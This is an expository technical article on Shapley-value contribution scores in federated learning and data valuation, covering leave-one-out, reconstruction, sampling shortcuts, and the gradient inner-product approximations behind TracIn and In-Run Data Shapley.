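# Shapley contribution scores in collaborative model training: what gradient inner products measure and when to trust them

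## How updates are averaged and how the Shapley value divides the credit

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to hand over. Each participant, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine, trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change. A server averages these changes, applies the average to the shared model and sends the updated model out again. Contribution scores divide the credit for the result among the participants. The most common way to calculate them, according to *FedRandom* (2026), is the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for sharing joint gains, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

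### Gradients and one round of averaging

A model is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written $\theta$. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples, and training means changing the parameters to lower the loss. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A short step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss on those examples, and the learning rate, written $\eta$, scales the step.

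Two gradients of the same model have the same number of entries, and their inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. A small step against one gradient also lowers the loss behind the other if the inner product is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. The inner product grows with the size of the entries. The cosine removes this effect by dividing the inner product by the length of each gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Both gradients in the example have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Multiplying one of them by ten raises the inner product to 240 but doesn't change the cosine.

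McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging with mobile phones in mind, since the text and photographs on a phone are private and its upload link is slow. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to the participants, or to a random fraction of them if there are many. Participant $i$ computes the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on its own data and returns it. The server then takes the step

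$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i \in N} w_i\, g_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{m_i}{\sum_{j \in N} m_j},$$

where $N$ is the group of participants and $m_i$ is the number of training examples that participant $i$ holds. Three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patient records would have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With these weights the sum equals the gradient on all the data pooled together, so the step is the one that a single owner of all the records would have taken.

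A participant usually takes many small steps on its own data, then reports the total change in the model's parameters. This reduces communication; McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. Researchers often treat the total change as a single gradient step and call it a pseudo-gradient, which leaves the formula above unchanged. Averaging works only because everyone starts the round from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images. The average of the two models performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either model alone.

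### What participants want scores for

Payment is the most frequent motive. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, describe a data market they were building with one of the largest hospitals in the United States. Patients submit part of their medical records, analysts pay to train models on them, and someone has to decide how much of the payment each patient receives. Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, give the example of competing insurance companies that train a common risk model and must agree beforehand on how to split its earnings. A poor scoring rule can also discourage sharing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning* that if a company earned as much credit for its January transactions as for those of the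 whole first quarter, it would have no reason to offer February and March. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) discusses free riders, who take the finished model and contribute little or nothing of use.

A server can also use the scores to guide training. It can select high-scoring participants for later rounds or give their updates more weight in the average. It can also check low-scoring participants for wrong labels, broken sensors or hostile intentions.

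The simplest score is the amount of data each participant reports. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, note that this relies on participants being honest. Even honest reports can mislead, because a small set of records that nobody else has may improve the model more than a large set of ordinary ones. The value of a participant's data depends on what the others contribute, so a score that reflects this has to be based on groups of participants.

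### Coalitions, marginal contributions and the Shapley value

A coalition $S$ is any subset of the participants, including the empty one. A utility function $u$ assigns each coalition a number that measures its performance, such as the accuracy on held-out examples of a model trained on the coalition's data. The marginal contribution of participant $i$ to a coalition $S$ that excludes $i$ is the change in utility when $i$ joins, $u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)$.

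This number varies with $S$. Someone who joins early may find everything still to be learned, while a latecomer with the same data adds almost nothing. The Shapley value removes the accident of timing by averaging over all orders in which the group could assemble:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ u(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - u(P_i^{\pi}) \right],$$

where $n$ is the number of participants, $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of participants who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders place the same people before $i$. Exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of them place the members of $S$ before $i$ and everybody else after, and collecting these gives the equivalent form

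$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \right].$$

A small example shows how the averaging works. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, take three people, A, B and C, on a project worth 100 points, with these utilities:

| Coalition | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 50 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 100 |

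The empty coalition has utility zero. In the order A, B, C, person A brings 50 points, B raises the total from 50 to 60 and so adds 10, and C raises it from 60 to 100 and adds 40. The six possible orders give:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 10 | 10 |
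| C, B, A | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 35 | 30 |

C achieves only 10 points alone, a fifth of what A or B achieves alone, yet receives nearly the same score because it complements either of them, while A and B largely duplicate each other and reach only 60 together. The coalition form gives the same result. It weights C's contribution by 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 each for joining A alone or B alone, and 1/3 for joining both, so C's score is 10/3 + 40/6 + 40/6 + 40/3 = 30. Liu and colleagues' general formula omits the normalising factor of $1/n$, which would triple every score here, although their worked example has the correct average.

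The case for the Shapley value over other rules is that it is the only one that satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the utility of the whole group. Symmetry requires equal scores for two participants who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null-player axiom requires a score of zero for a participant who adds nothing to any coalition. Linearity requires the score for a sum of utilities to equal the sum of the scores for each utility. Shapley himself listed three axioms (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*), because his efficiency condition also covers null players.

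Linearity has less to do with fairness than the other three, but it is convenient. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) observe in *What is your data worth?* that performance on a test set is usually a sum over test examples, so one can score participants separately for each example and add up the results.

The axioms don't specify which utility to use, and that choice can change the scores completely. Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values for 22 British health centres whose patient data trained models to predict three kinds of cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that its records on average made the predictions worse. They thought this was probably because age, the strongest predictor in the general population, did not separate healthy from diagnosed patients in that centre's data. Someone must also supply held-out data for measuring performance. *Knowledge-Free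 Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists the need to agree on a test set and the amount of computation required as the two major limitations of Shapley scores in federated learning.

### Leave-one-out

The leave-one-out score, $u(N) - u(N \setminus \{i\})$, is the utility of the full group minus its utility without participant $i$. It takes much less computation than the Shapley value because it needs only $n + 1$ utilities. In the example, it gives A and B 100 − 90 = 10 points each and C 100 − 60 = 40, so C moves from last place to first. Leave-one-out counts only the orders in which a participant joins last, when A and B each add little because the other has already joined. If two hospitals held identical records, removing either would change nothing, so both would score zero even if theirs were the only useful records in the group.

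The three leave-one-out scores add up to 60, which leaves 40 of the 100 points unassigned, so leave-one-out violates the efficiency axiom. Ghorbani and Zou write that leave-one-out violates their fairness conditions, but it satisfies all the conditions they list (the null-player axiom, symmetry and linearity). These axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely only when efficiency is added. Without it, other averages of marginal contributions also satisfy them, including the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight.

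Their experiments are a stronger argument against leave-one-out than their axioms. They mislabelled some examples in three data sets, trained a different type of model on each, and inspected the training examples in order, starting with the lowest score. They needed the fewest inspections to find the wrong labels when they ranked the examples by Shapley value. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but was about as good as random inspection for the other two models.

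Leave-one-out is still used partly for privacy reasons. Many federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no individual update. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) explains that a participant can still subtract its own update from the combined model and evaluate what remains. But the participant is then reporting its own score and has an incentive to inflate it.

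### Retraining and reconstruction

The utility $u(S)$ of a coalition $S$ of companies or hospitals has to be measured. The most literal way is to train a model for each coalition, starting from the initial parameters $\theta_0$ and running the entire federated training with only the members of $S$. The final model's performance on held-out data is then $u(S)$. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues call this the retraining game. Its scores concern what would have happened if a participant had never joined and the others had trained a different model from the first round on.

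A group of $n$ participants has $2^n$ coalitions, so ten participants require 1,024 models and twenty require more than a million. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* puts the number for ten participants at 10!, or 3,628,800, but this is the number of orders in which participants can join. Many orders pass through the same coalitions, so each of the 1,024 models can be trained once and its utility reused. Even so, *Rewarding the Heroes* considers exact computation infeasible beyond about twenty participants. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, a survey by Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), gives the total time as the number of utilities times the time to compute each, which it puts at anything from hours to months for models that need retraining.

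Wang and colleagues point out that federated learning adds a practical obstacle, because all participants would have to stay available and exchange updates again for every coalition. They also object in principle, because the Shapley value treats a coalition as an unordered set, while a federated model depends on who took part when.

Reconstruction avoids the extra training. The group trains once, and the server keeps every update that it receives. After round $t$ the server goes back to the parameters $\theta_t$ from which the round began and applies only the updates of coalition $S$:

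$$\theta_t^{S} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i \in S} \frac{m_i}{\sum_{j \in S} m_j}\, g_i .$$

It measures the performance $v$ of this recombined model on validation data and sets $u_t(S) = v(\theta_t^S) - v(\theta_t)$, the gain that $S$ alone would have produced in that round. It does this for every coalition and then computes each participant's Shapley value for the round. A participant's final score is the sum of these values over all rounds.

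Papers differ in how they weight the updates within a coalition. Geimer and colleagues and Liu and colleagues rescale the weights for each coalition so that they add up to one, as in the formula above. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues keep each update's weight from the full average, so the coalition's update is $g_S = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, g_i$. If the hospital with 100 of the 1,000 records were a coalition by itself, its update would move the model by a full step under the rescaled weights and by a tenth of that step under the fixed ones. The two methods give the same update for the whole group but can differ for every smaller coalition.

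*Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) notes that, by linearity, if a coalition's utility is the sum of its gains in the separate rounds, each member's score is the sum of its scores in those rounds. By efficiency, the scores for round $t$ add up to $v(\theta_{t+1}) - v(\theta_t)$, and the scores for the whole run add up to the total improvement from the first model to the last. A participant whom the server did not select in a round is a null player in that round and scores zero.

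Jaramillo Velez and colleagues doubt that linearity has much practical relevance in this setting, because updates build on one another and their effects do not simply add. The Shapley value of a sum is still always the sum of the Shapley values, but one can dispute whether a sum of one-round gains describes well what a coalition would have achieved. In round 5, every coalition, even one without participant $i$, starts from a model that already contains $i$'s updates from rounds 1 to 4, and the other participants computed their own gradients on that model. Reconstruction therefore leaves out a participant's update one round at a time and keeps the rest of the recorded run unchanged. Suppose only one hospital has seen a rare disease, and the model learns to recognise it in the first round. Reconstruction credits the hospital with that gain in round 1 but may give it little credit in later rounds,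 since every coalition inherits the ability. Under retraining, coalitions without that hospital would never learn to recognise the disease.

A group that wants to pay for work already done may reasonably prefer scores based on the recorded run, but a group deciding whether to admit or exclude a member needs to know how training would turn out without that member. Neither measure is the one true contribution. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) acknowledges that there is no universally established ground truth and uses the Shapley value as a reference because earlier work did.

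Scoring each round separately also makes a participant's total depend on when the server selects it. Training improves a model quickly at first and slowly near the end. If accuracy rises from 0.10 to 0.60 in the first round and from 0.90 to 0.91 in the twentieth, the first round's participants divide fifty times as much credit as the twentieth's. Two participants with identical data can therefore get very different totals if the server selects them in different rounds. Wang and colleagues found that dividing each round's scores by their overall size made participants with wrong labels much easier to pick out, but the adjusted scores no longer satisfy efficiency or linearity. Geimer and colleagues instead give early rounds more weight. Over ten rounds, the first counts fully, the second counts nine tenths, and so on.

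In the same study, Wang and colleagues compared reconstructed Shapley scores with reconstructed leave-one-out scores. They divided images of handwritten digits among 100 participants, flipped some of the labels held by 20 of them, and selected ten participants per round. The two scores worked about equally well for identifying the participants with flipped labels when everyone had a random sample of the images. Shapley scores worked better when each participant held only a few of the ten digits. With the same uneven division, Wang and colleagues also repeated the training without the lowest-scoring participants. Leave-one-out scores then gave the more accurate model, as long as few participants were dropped. The advantage of the Shapley value is smaller here than in Ghorbani and Zou's experiments, and it depends on the task.

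### Fewer coalitions, fewer evaluations

Even without retraining, a full calculation needs $2^n$ performance measurements in every round. Permutation sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over some of them. The server draws a random order, adds the participants' updates one at a time, measures the model after each addition, and records each change as one sample of that participant's marginal contribution. More orders bring the averages closer to the Shapley values. If the utility ranges over an interval of length $r$, then

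$$\frac{2r^2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2n}{\delta}$$

random orders are enough for every score to lie within $\varepsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Wang and colleagues obtain this from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded random draws strays from its expected value.

For small groups, the guarantee requires more measurements than evaluating every coalition. If accuracy is measured from 0 to 1, ten participants need about 4,800 orders of ten measurements each to keep the error to at most 0.05 with 95 per cent probability, while only 1,024 coalitions exist. The bound requires fewer measurements than full enumeration once there are seventeen participants. With thirty, it requires about 170,000, compared with more than a billion for full enumeration. The bound assumes the worst case, and practitioners usually stop when the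 averages have settled.

Truncation saves work within each order. Later arrivals tend to add less, so Ghorbani and Zou stop measuring once the coalition's utility is close enough to that of the full group, and they give everyone still to come zero. This introduces a small systematic error. With a tolerance of 15 points in the three-person example, the calculation stops as soon as C and one other person have joined, because 90 is within 15 of 100. Whoever comes last in those four orders then gets zero instead of 10. A and B drop from 35 to about 31.7 each, C stays at 30, and nearly 7 of the 100 points are credited to no one.

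GTG-Shapley, the method of Liu and colleagues, applies truncation to reconstructed models at two levels. If a whole round improves the model by less than a set threshold, every participant scores zero for that round and the server measures no coalitions. Otherwise, the server samples joining orders and truncates each one as Ghorbani and Zou do. Liu and colleagues noticed that the gains concentrate at the front of each order, where the first participant always appears to contribute a great deal, so a participant who by chance rarely came first would score too low. Their method therefore rotates the participants through the leading positions and shuffles only the rest. Skipping whole rounds is risky because a round in which one participant helps as much as another harms shows no net improvement, and both then score zero.

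Liu and colleagues tested GTG-Shapley on handwritten digits with ten participants, dividing the data in five ways and comparing the scores with those from retraining on every coalition. When all participants had similar data, GTG-Shapley was 7.4 times as fast as the best competing method. Its scores stayed within 0.01 of the retraining scores on every distance measure in four of the five settings. They did not when different participants specialised in different digits, which is also the setting where a fair division of credit is hardest to guess. Because accuracy cannot exceed 1, ten participants' scores average at most 0.1, so an error of 0.01 is at least a tenth of the average score.

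Even with these shortcuts, the server must make a pass over the validation data for each coalition it does not skip. Liu and colleagues found that such measurements took about 98.5 per cent of the computing time in plain round-by-round reconstruction with ten participants. Without shortcuts, a run of 100 rounds with ten participants needs 102,400 passes, or more than 900 million predictions on the 8,920 test images in their experiments. *Rewarding the Heroes* notes that sampling methods still need thousands of retrainings or passes to keep random error under control. Computing a single gradient on the validation data takes about as much computation as a few passes, and taking its inner product with each participant's gradient adds very little, so many methods use that inner product in place of measured performance.

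## The inner product with a validation gradient

A server can predict how a coalition's update would change the model's loss without applying the update. It computes the gradient of the loss on its validation data, called the validation gradient $h$, and takes one inner product with $h$ per participant. The prediction is a first-order Taylor approximation. The resulting Shapley values have simple formulas that depend on how the server weights the updates within a coalition.

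### From a loss reduction to an inner product

Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's loss on the validation data. Loss suits this purpose better than accuracy, because most tiny changes in the parameters leave accuracy exactly where it was, and then it jumps when a prediction flips. Coalition $S$ would move the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_t - \eta\, g_S$, and its utility for the round is the amount by which this lowers the loss:

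$$u(S) = L(\theta_t) - L(\theta_t - \eta\, g_S).$$

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a curved function with the straight one that has the same value and slope at the starting point. For a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters,

$$L(\theta_t + \Delta) \approx L(\theta_t) + h \cdot \Delta .$$

Setting $\Delta = -\eta\, g_S$ and subtracting from the starting loss gives

$$u(S) \approx \eta\, g_S \cdot h .$$

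If $h$ is (3, 4), the coalition's update is (4, 3) and the learning rate is 0.01, the predicted reduction is 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. The error from the neglected terms shrinks with the square of the step, so halving the step halves the prediction but cuts the error to about a quarter.

The inner product $g_S \cdot h$ is the rate at which the validation loss initially falls as the model's parameters move in the coalition's direction. It measures the effect on that loss only, and whoever chooses the validation data determines the loss. A children's hospital may have a positive inner product if the validation patients are children and a negative one if they are adults, even though its records and gradient are the same in both cases. The rate also applies to only one point in training. Once the model has learned what it can from a participant's records, the gradient on those records shrinks, and so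 does the inner product.

Once the server has each participant's inner product, $a_i = g_i \cdot h$, it can compute any coalition's utility with simple arithmetic. In practice, $g_i$ and $h$ are both estimated from samples of data, which adds sampling error.

### Fixed weights

Suppose that each update keeps the weight $w_i$ that it has in the full average, so that $g_S = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, g_i$. The utility of a coalition is then a sum with one term per member:

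$$u(S) \approx \eta \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, a_i .$$

Participant $i$ adds $\eta\, w_i\, a_i$ to every coalition, whoever else belongs to it. Game theorists call such a game additive. The average of a constant over all joining orders is that constant, so the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \eta\, w_i\, a_i .$$

Leave-one-out gives the same number, because joining last is worth exactly as much as joining first. So does the Banzhaf value.

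Suppose the three hospitals, with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, have inner products of 5, 0 and 4. Their scores, leaving out $\eta$, are 0.5, 0 and 2.4, which add up to the 2.9 predicted for the whole group. The smallest hospital has the most helpful gradient, but the largest scores almost five times as high because its gradient has a weight of 0.6 in the step.

*Power in Sharing Networks with a priori Unions* (2025) observes that in an additive game, where a player adds the same value to every coalition, the Shapley value equals what the player achieves alone, so computing it is interesting only for games that are not additive. *Rewarding the Heroes* raises a similar objection to inner-product scores in federated learning. Under a linear approximation, two groups together are worth exactly the sum of their separate values, which makes the Shapley analysis "redundant". The paper adds that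 a participant whose gradient repeats what others supply could earn a large reward for contributing nothing new. Its method therefore measures the actual loss after each coalition's step.

The Shapley axioms determine which formula to use, even though averaging over coalitions adds nothing here. Without them, $a_i$, $w_i\, a_i$ and the cosine of $g_i$ with $h$ would all seem reasonable ways to score participants. Only $\eta\, w_i\, a_i$ satisfies the four axioms for this utility. The cosine doesn't depend on an update's length or weight, so the cosines don't add up to the predicted loss reduction. The server can compute the Shapley scores with a single pass over the validation data.

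Whether repeated gradients deserve less credit depends on the length of the step. Two hospitals with identical records send identical gradients, and if the step is short, each supplies half of their joint movement. Measuring the actual loss would then give them almost the same scores as the inner product, but with much more computation. A duplicate becomes worthless only when the other updates already move the model to a point where going further in the same direction no longer lowers the loss. This happens because of the loss's curvature, which the straight-line approximation omits.

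*Rewarding the Heroes* also uses the inner product in part of its calculation. It clusters participants with similar gradients, estimates a Shapley value for each cluster from measured losses, and divides that value among the cluster's members according to $a_i$. Members whose inner product is zero or negative receive nothing, and the shares of the others grow exponentially with $a_i$. In the paper's setting, an outstanding member receives 148 times as much as an average one, a ratio that follows from neither the axioms nor the loss reduction.

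### Rescaled weights

The scores change if the server rescales the weights within each coalition to add up to one, as GTG-Shapley does. If all participants hold the same number of examples, a coalition's update is then the mean of its members' gradients, and its utility is the mean of their inner products, again leaving out $\eta$. The empty coalition doesn't change the model, so its utility is zero.

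Let participant $i$ join a coalition $S$ of $s$ others. If $s = 0$, the utility rises from zero to $a_i$. Otherwise, with $\bar a_S$ for the mean inner product in $S$, the change is

$$\frac{s\, \bar a_S + a_i}{s+1} - \bar a_S = \frac{a_i - \bar a_S}{s+1}.$$

In a random order, participant $i$ is equally likely to find 0, 1, 2 or any other number of people there before it, up to $n-1$. Those people are a random sample of the others, so $\bar a_S$ is on average equal to $\bar a_{-i}$, the mean inner product of everyone except $i$. Averaging over the $n$ possible positions gives

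$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\left[ a_i + \sum_{s=1}^{n-1} \frac{a_i - \bar a_{-i}}{s+1} \right] = \frac{1}{n}\Big[ a_i + (H_n - 1)(a_i - \bar a_{-i}) \Big],$$

where $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ is the $n$-th harmonic number. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, prove the same formula for a different purpose. They check whether a statistical model fits its data by averaging one number per observation, and use Shapley values to find the observations that drive the result.

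Three participants P, Q and R with inner products 3, 2 and 1 show how this works:

| Order of joining | P adds | Q adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| P, R, Q | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Q, P, R | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Q, R, P | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| R, P, Q | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R, Q, P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.417 | 0.667 | −0.083 |

The formula gives the same values. Since $H_3 - 1 = 5/6$, R's score is one third of 1 + (5/6)(1 − 2.5), or −0.083. The three scores add up to 2, the mean inner product of the whole group.

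R's score is negative even though its gradient lowers the validation loss, because whenever R joins others, its update takes weight away from their better ones. With fixed weights of one third each, the scores would be 1, 0.667 and 0.333. A participant can therefore have a negative score under rescaled weights without harming the model. When the others' mean is positive, a negative score means that $a_i$ is less than $1 - 1/H_n$ times that mean. This threshold is 45 per cent of the others' mean in a group of three, 66 per cent in a group of ten and 81 per cent in a group of a hundred, so in a large group a participant who is only somewhat below average can score below zero.

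When dataset sizes are equal, rescaling never changes the order of participants, because a higher inner product always gives a higher score, but it does widen the gaps between scores. The difference between any two participants' scores is 2.25 times as large as under fixed weights in a group of three, 3.1 times in a group of ten and 5.2 times in a group of a hundred. Rescaling therefore matters if the server excludes everybody with a negative score or pays in proportion to the scores, but not if it only ranks participants.

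Leave-one-out no longer agrees with the Shapley value either. It gives participant $i$ a score of $(a_i - \bar a_{-i})/n$, which is 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for the three participants in the example. These scores always add to zero, however much the group improves the model. In the Shapley formula, all of the credit for that improvement comes from the term $a_i/n$, which participant $i$ earns by joining first.

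Unequal datasets break the closed form. If participant $i$ holds $m_i$ examples and coalition $S$ holds $m_S$, then $i$ changes the coalition's utility by

$$\frac{m_i}{m_S + m_i}\,(a_i - \bar a_S),$$

where $\bar a_S$ is now a mean weighted by dataset size. This depends on who is in the coalition as well as on how many there are, so the sum no longer collapses into a harmonic number. The server can still calculate the scores from the inner products and the dataset sizes, without another pass over the validation data. For the three hospitals, the results are:

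| Hospital | Inner product | Score with fixed weights | Score with rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 records | 5 | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 300 records | 0 | 0 | −1.26 |
| 600 records | 4 | 2.4 | 2.18 |

Both columns of scores add up to 2.9. Under fixed weights, the hospital with 300 records has no effect on the loss, so it is a null player. Under rescaled weights, it gets a large negative score because it dilutes the others' updates. The small hospital's score quadruples because it moves the model by a full step when it comes first in the order. It still ranks below the largest hospital despite its higher inner product, so the ranking guarantee holds only for datasets of equal size.

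For large groups there is an approximate formula that does allow unequal datasets. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, keep one data owner fixed, draw the other owners at random from a common population, and let their number grow. They assume that a coalition's utility is a smooth function of the average of certain features over all its pooled examples. The rescaled first-order utility has this form, with each example's gradient as its features. In the notation used here, their leading term becomes

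$$\phi_i \approx \frac{m_i}{\bar m}\,(a_i - a^*)\,\frac{H_{n-1}}{n},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average dataset size and $a^*$ the average inner product over the examples in the population. A large dataset thus magnifies a score in either direction, and in a big enough group the sign depends only on whether the participant is above or below average.

The harmonic factor differs from the exact one for equal datasets, which is $H_n - 1$. Tamine and colleagues approximate a newcomer's share of a coalition with $k$ others as $1/k$ instead of $1/(k+1)$, and they include the credit for joining first in the error term. Both simplifications stay within the $1/n$ order of error that their theorem permits. But the leading term is only of order $(\log n)/n$, so the relative error falls very slowly as $n$ grows. With a thousand participants, their factor is 7.48 and the exact one is 6.49, a difference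 of 15 per cent.

The same scale matters for methods that sample joining orders. In a large group every score is close to zero, so even a tiny error can be as large as the score itself. Tamine and colleagues show that the relative error of permutation sampling goes to zero if the number of orders grows faster than $n^2/(\log n)^2$, which is about 21,000 for a thousand participants. This requirement is cautious, since in their simulations with 50 to 3,500 data owners, permutation sampling approached the leading term faster than the worst-case analysis predicted.

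### Adding up a training run

A single step is only a small part of a training run, which may have hundreds of thousands of steps. By linearity, one-step scores add up, as scores for separate rounds do. With fixed weights, the score for a run is therefore a sum of inner products, each multiplied by the learning rate and the weight for its step.

Researchers who study individual training examples arrived at this sum before anyone connected it with the Shapley value. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, wanted to know which training examples had led a model to a particular prediction. If training uses one example per step, the answer is straightforward: any change in the loss on a test example $z'$ during a step comes from the training example used in that step. Adding up the reductions over all steps that used example $z$ gives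 its influence. They approximate each reduction by an inner product and call the result TracIn:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z \text{ used at } t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z'),$$

where $\ell(\theta, z)$ is the loss on example $z$.

Most training steps use a batch of several examples. Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the exact loss change among the examples in a batch, which is the kind of problem Shapley invented his value to solve. The first-order approximation avoids this problem because the predicted change is already a sum with one term per example. In a batch of $b$ examples, each receives its own inner product divided by $b$. The prediction was also accurate in a digit-recognition model with 240,000 parameters, where predicted and actual loss changes had a correlation of 0.978 over 100 randomly chosen test images.

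Replaying every step of a long run is impractical, so they also proposed adding up inner products at only a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting models, cautions that this may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoints matters. In the digit experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the last checkpoint did, because late in training the loss has flattened and the gradients are small.

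The best-known test in "Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" used no validation data, so it is weaker evidence for validation inner products than it may appear. The paper changed the labels of 10 per cent of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two older methods. But an image's influence on its own loss is the inner product of its gradient with itself, which measures only how long the gradient is.

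Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) derived the same sum from the Shapley value in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, and called their method In-Run Data Shapley. At each training step, the players are the examples in the batch, and a subset's utility is how much the validation loss would have fallen if the step had used only that subset, starting from the real run's parameters. Each example keeps its weight when others are absent, so the utility is additive to first order, and an example's score is the inner product of its gradient with the validation gradient, times the learning rate. Summing these scores over steps gives TracIn. The paper calls this sum TracIN-Ideal, a name Garima and colleagues had used for the exact change in loss.

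This method applies reconstruction to each training step, so the scores again describe only the recorded run. Because the scores are computed during training, the validation data must be available before training starts. Otherwise, one has to save checkpoints and use them to approximate the scores.

### Computing the inner products during training

In federated learning, the server already holds each participant's update, so the update's inner product with $h$ is easy to compute. Scoring individual examples is harder because normal training computes only the summed gradient of a batch, and computing a separate gradient for each example would make training many times slower. Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid this with the "ghost dot-product", which computes the inner product of two gradients without constructing either.

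A neural network consists of layers, and a typical layer multiplies a list of inputs $x$ by a table of weights to obtain a list of outputs. Training then works backwards from the loss through the layers, a procedure called backpropagation, and determines how much the loss would change with each output. Call this second list $e$. The gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $k$ is the product $x_j e_k$. For two examples, with lists $x, e$ and $x', e'$, the inner product of their gradients in this layer is therefore

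$$\sum_{j,k} x_j e_k\, x'_j e'_k = \Big(\sum_j x_j x'_j\Big)\Big(\sum_k e_k e'_k\Big) = (x \cdot x')(e \cdot e').$$

Let $x$ = (1, 2) and $e$ = (3, 1) for a training example, and $x'$ = (2, 1) and $e'$ = (1, 1) for a validation example. The first gradient has entries 3, 1, 6 and 2, and the second has entries 2, 2, 1 and 1, so their inner product is 6 + 2 + 6 + 2 = 16. Multiplying the dot products $x \cdot x'$ = 4 and $e \cdot e'$ = 4 gives the same result. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the entry-by-entry calculation takes a million multiplications, while the calculation from dot products takes about 2,000.

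The calculation fits into an ordinary training step. The computer adds the validation example to the training batch and runs one backpropagation on the summed loss. No example affects another's loss, so this yields a separate list $e$ for each example in every layer. For each training example, the computer multiplies the two small inner products in each layer and adds the results over all layers to get the full inner product. It then reuses the stored lists to compute the gradient of the training batch alone and updates the model without a second backpropagation.

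In text, each passage has one list of inputs per position, and the calculation has to compare every position in one passage with every position in the other. If each passage has $T$ positions, this takes less memory than constructing the gradients only when $2T^2$ is smaller than the number of weights in the layer.

### Tests on a language model

Wang, Mittal and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on the Pile, a large public collection of text, after removing copyrighted material. On one GPU, training with first-order scores ran almost as fast as training without them. Adding a second-order term, which accounts for interactions between examples, roughly doubled the running time. Both were more than thirty times as fast as computing a separate gradient for each example.

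Researchers tested the approximation by drawing 20 random subsets from a batch, applying each subset's update, and comparing the actual change in loss with the predicted one. The average error was below 5 per cent at a learning rate of 0.001 and below 10 per cent at 0.0001. They had expected the lower rate to give the smaller error, and attribute the reversal to rounding, since the changes in loss were extremely small. Before averaging, they also discarded 20 per cent of the cases as outliers, because the relative error becomes very large when the actual change is close to zero. The averages therefore fairly describe the error for subsets that clearly affect the loss, but are less informative about subsets that contribute almost nothing.

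Another test checked whether the scores find relevant text even when it shares few words with the validation text. The researchers took a passage from the training data, had GPT-4 write new versions of it, and used these as validation data. When the new version was a close paraphrase, the original ranked first among about 320,000 passages. When the new version shared only its topic with the original, the original still ranked about 146th on average. It ranked 292nd with influence functions, an older method that estimates the effect of removing an example, and about 20,900th with a search method based on matching words.

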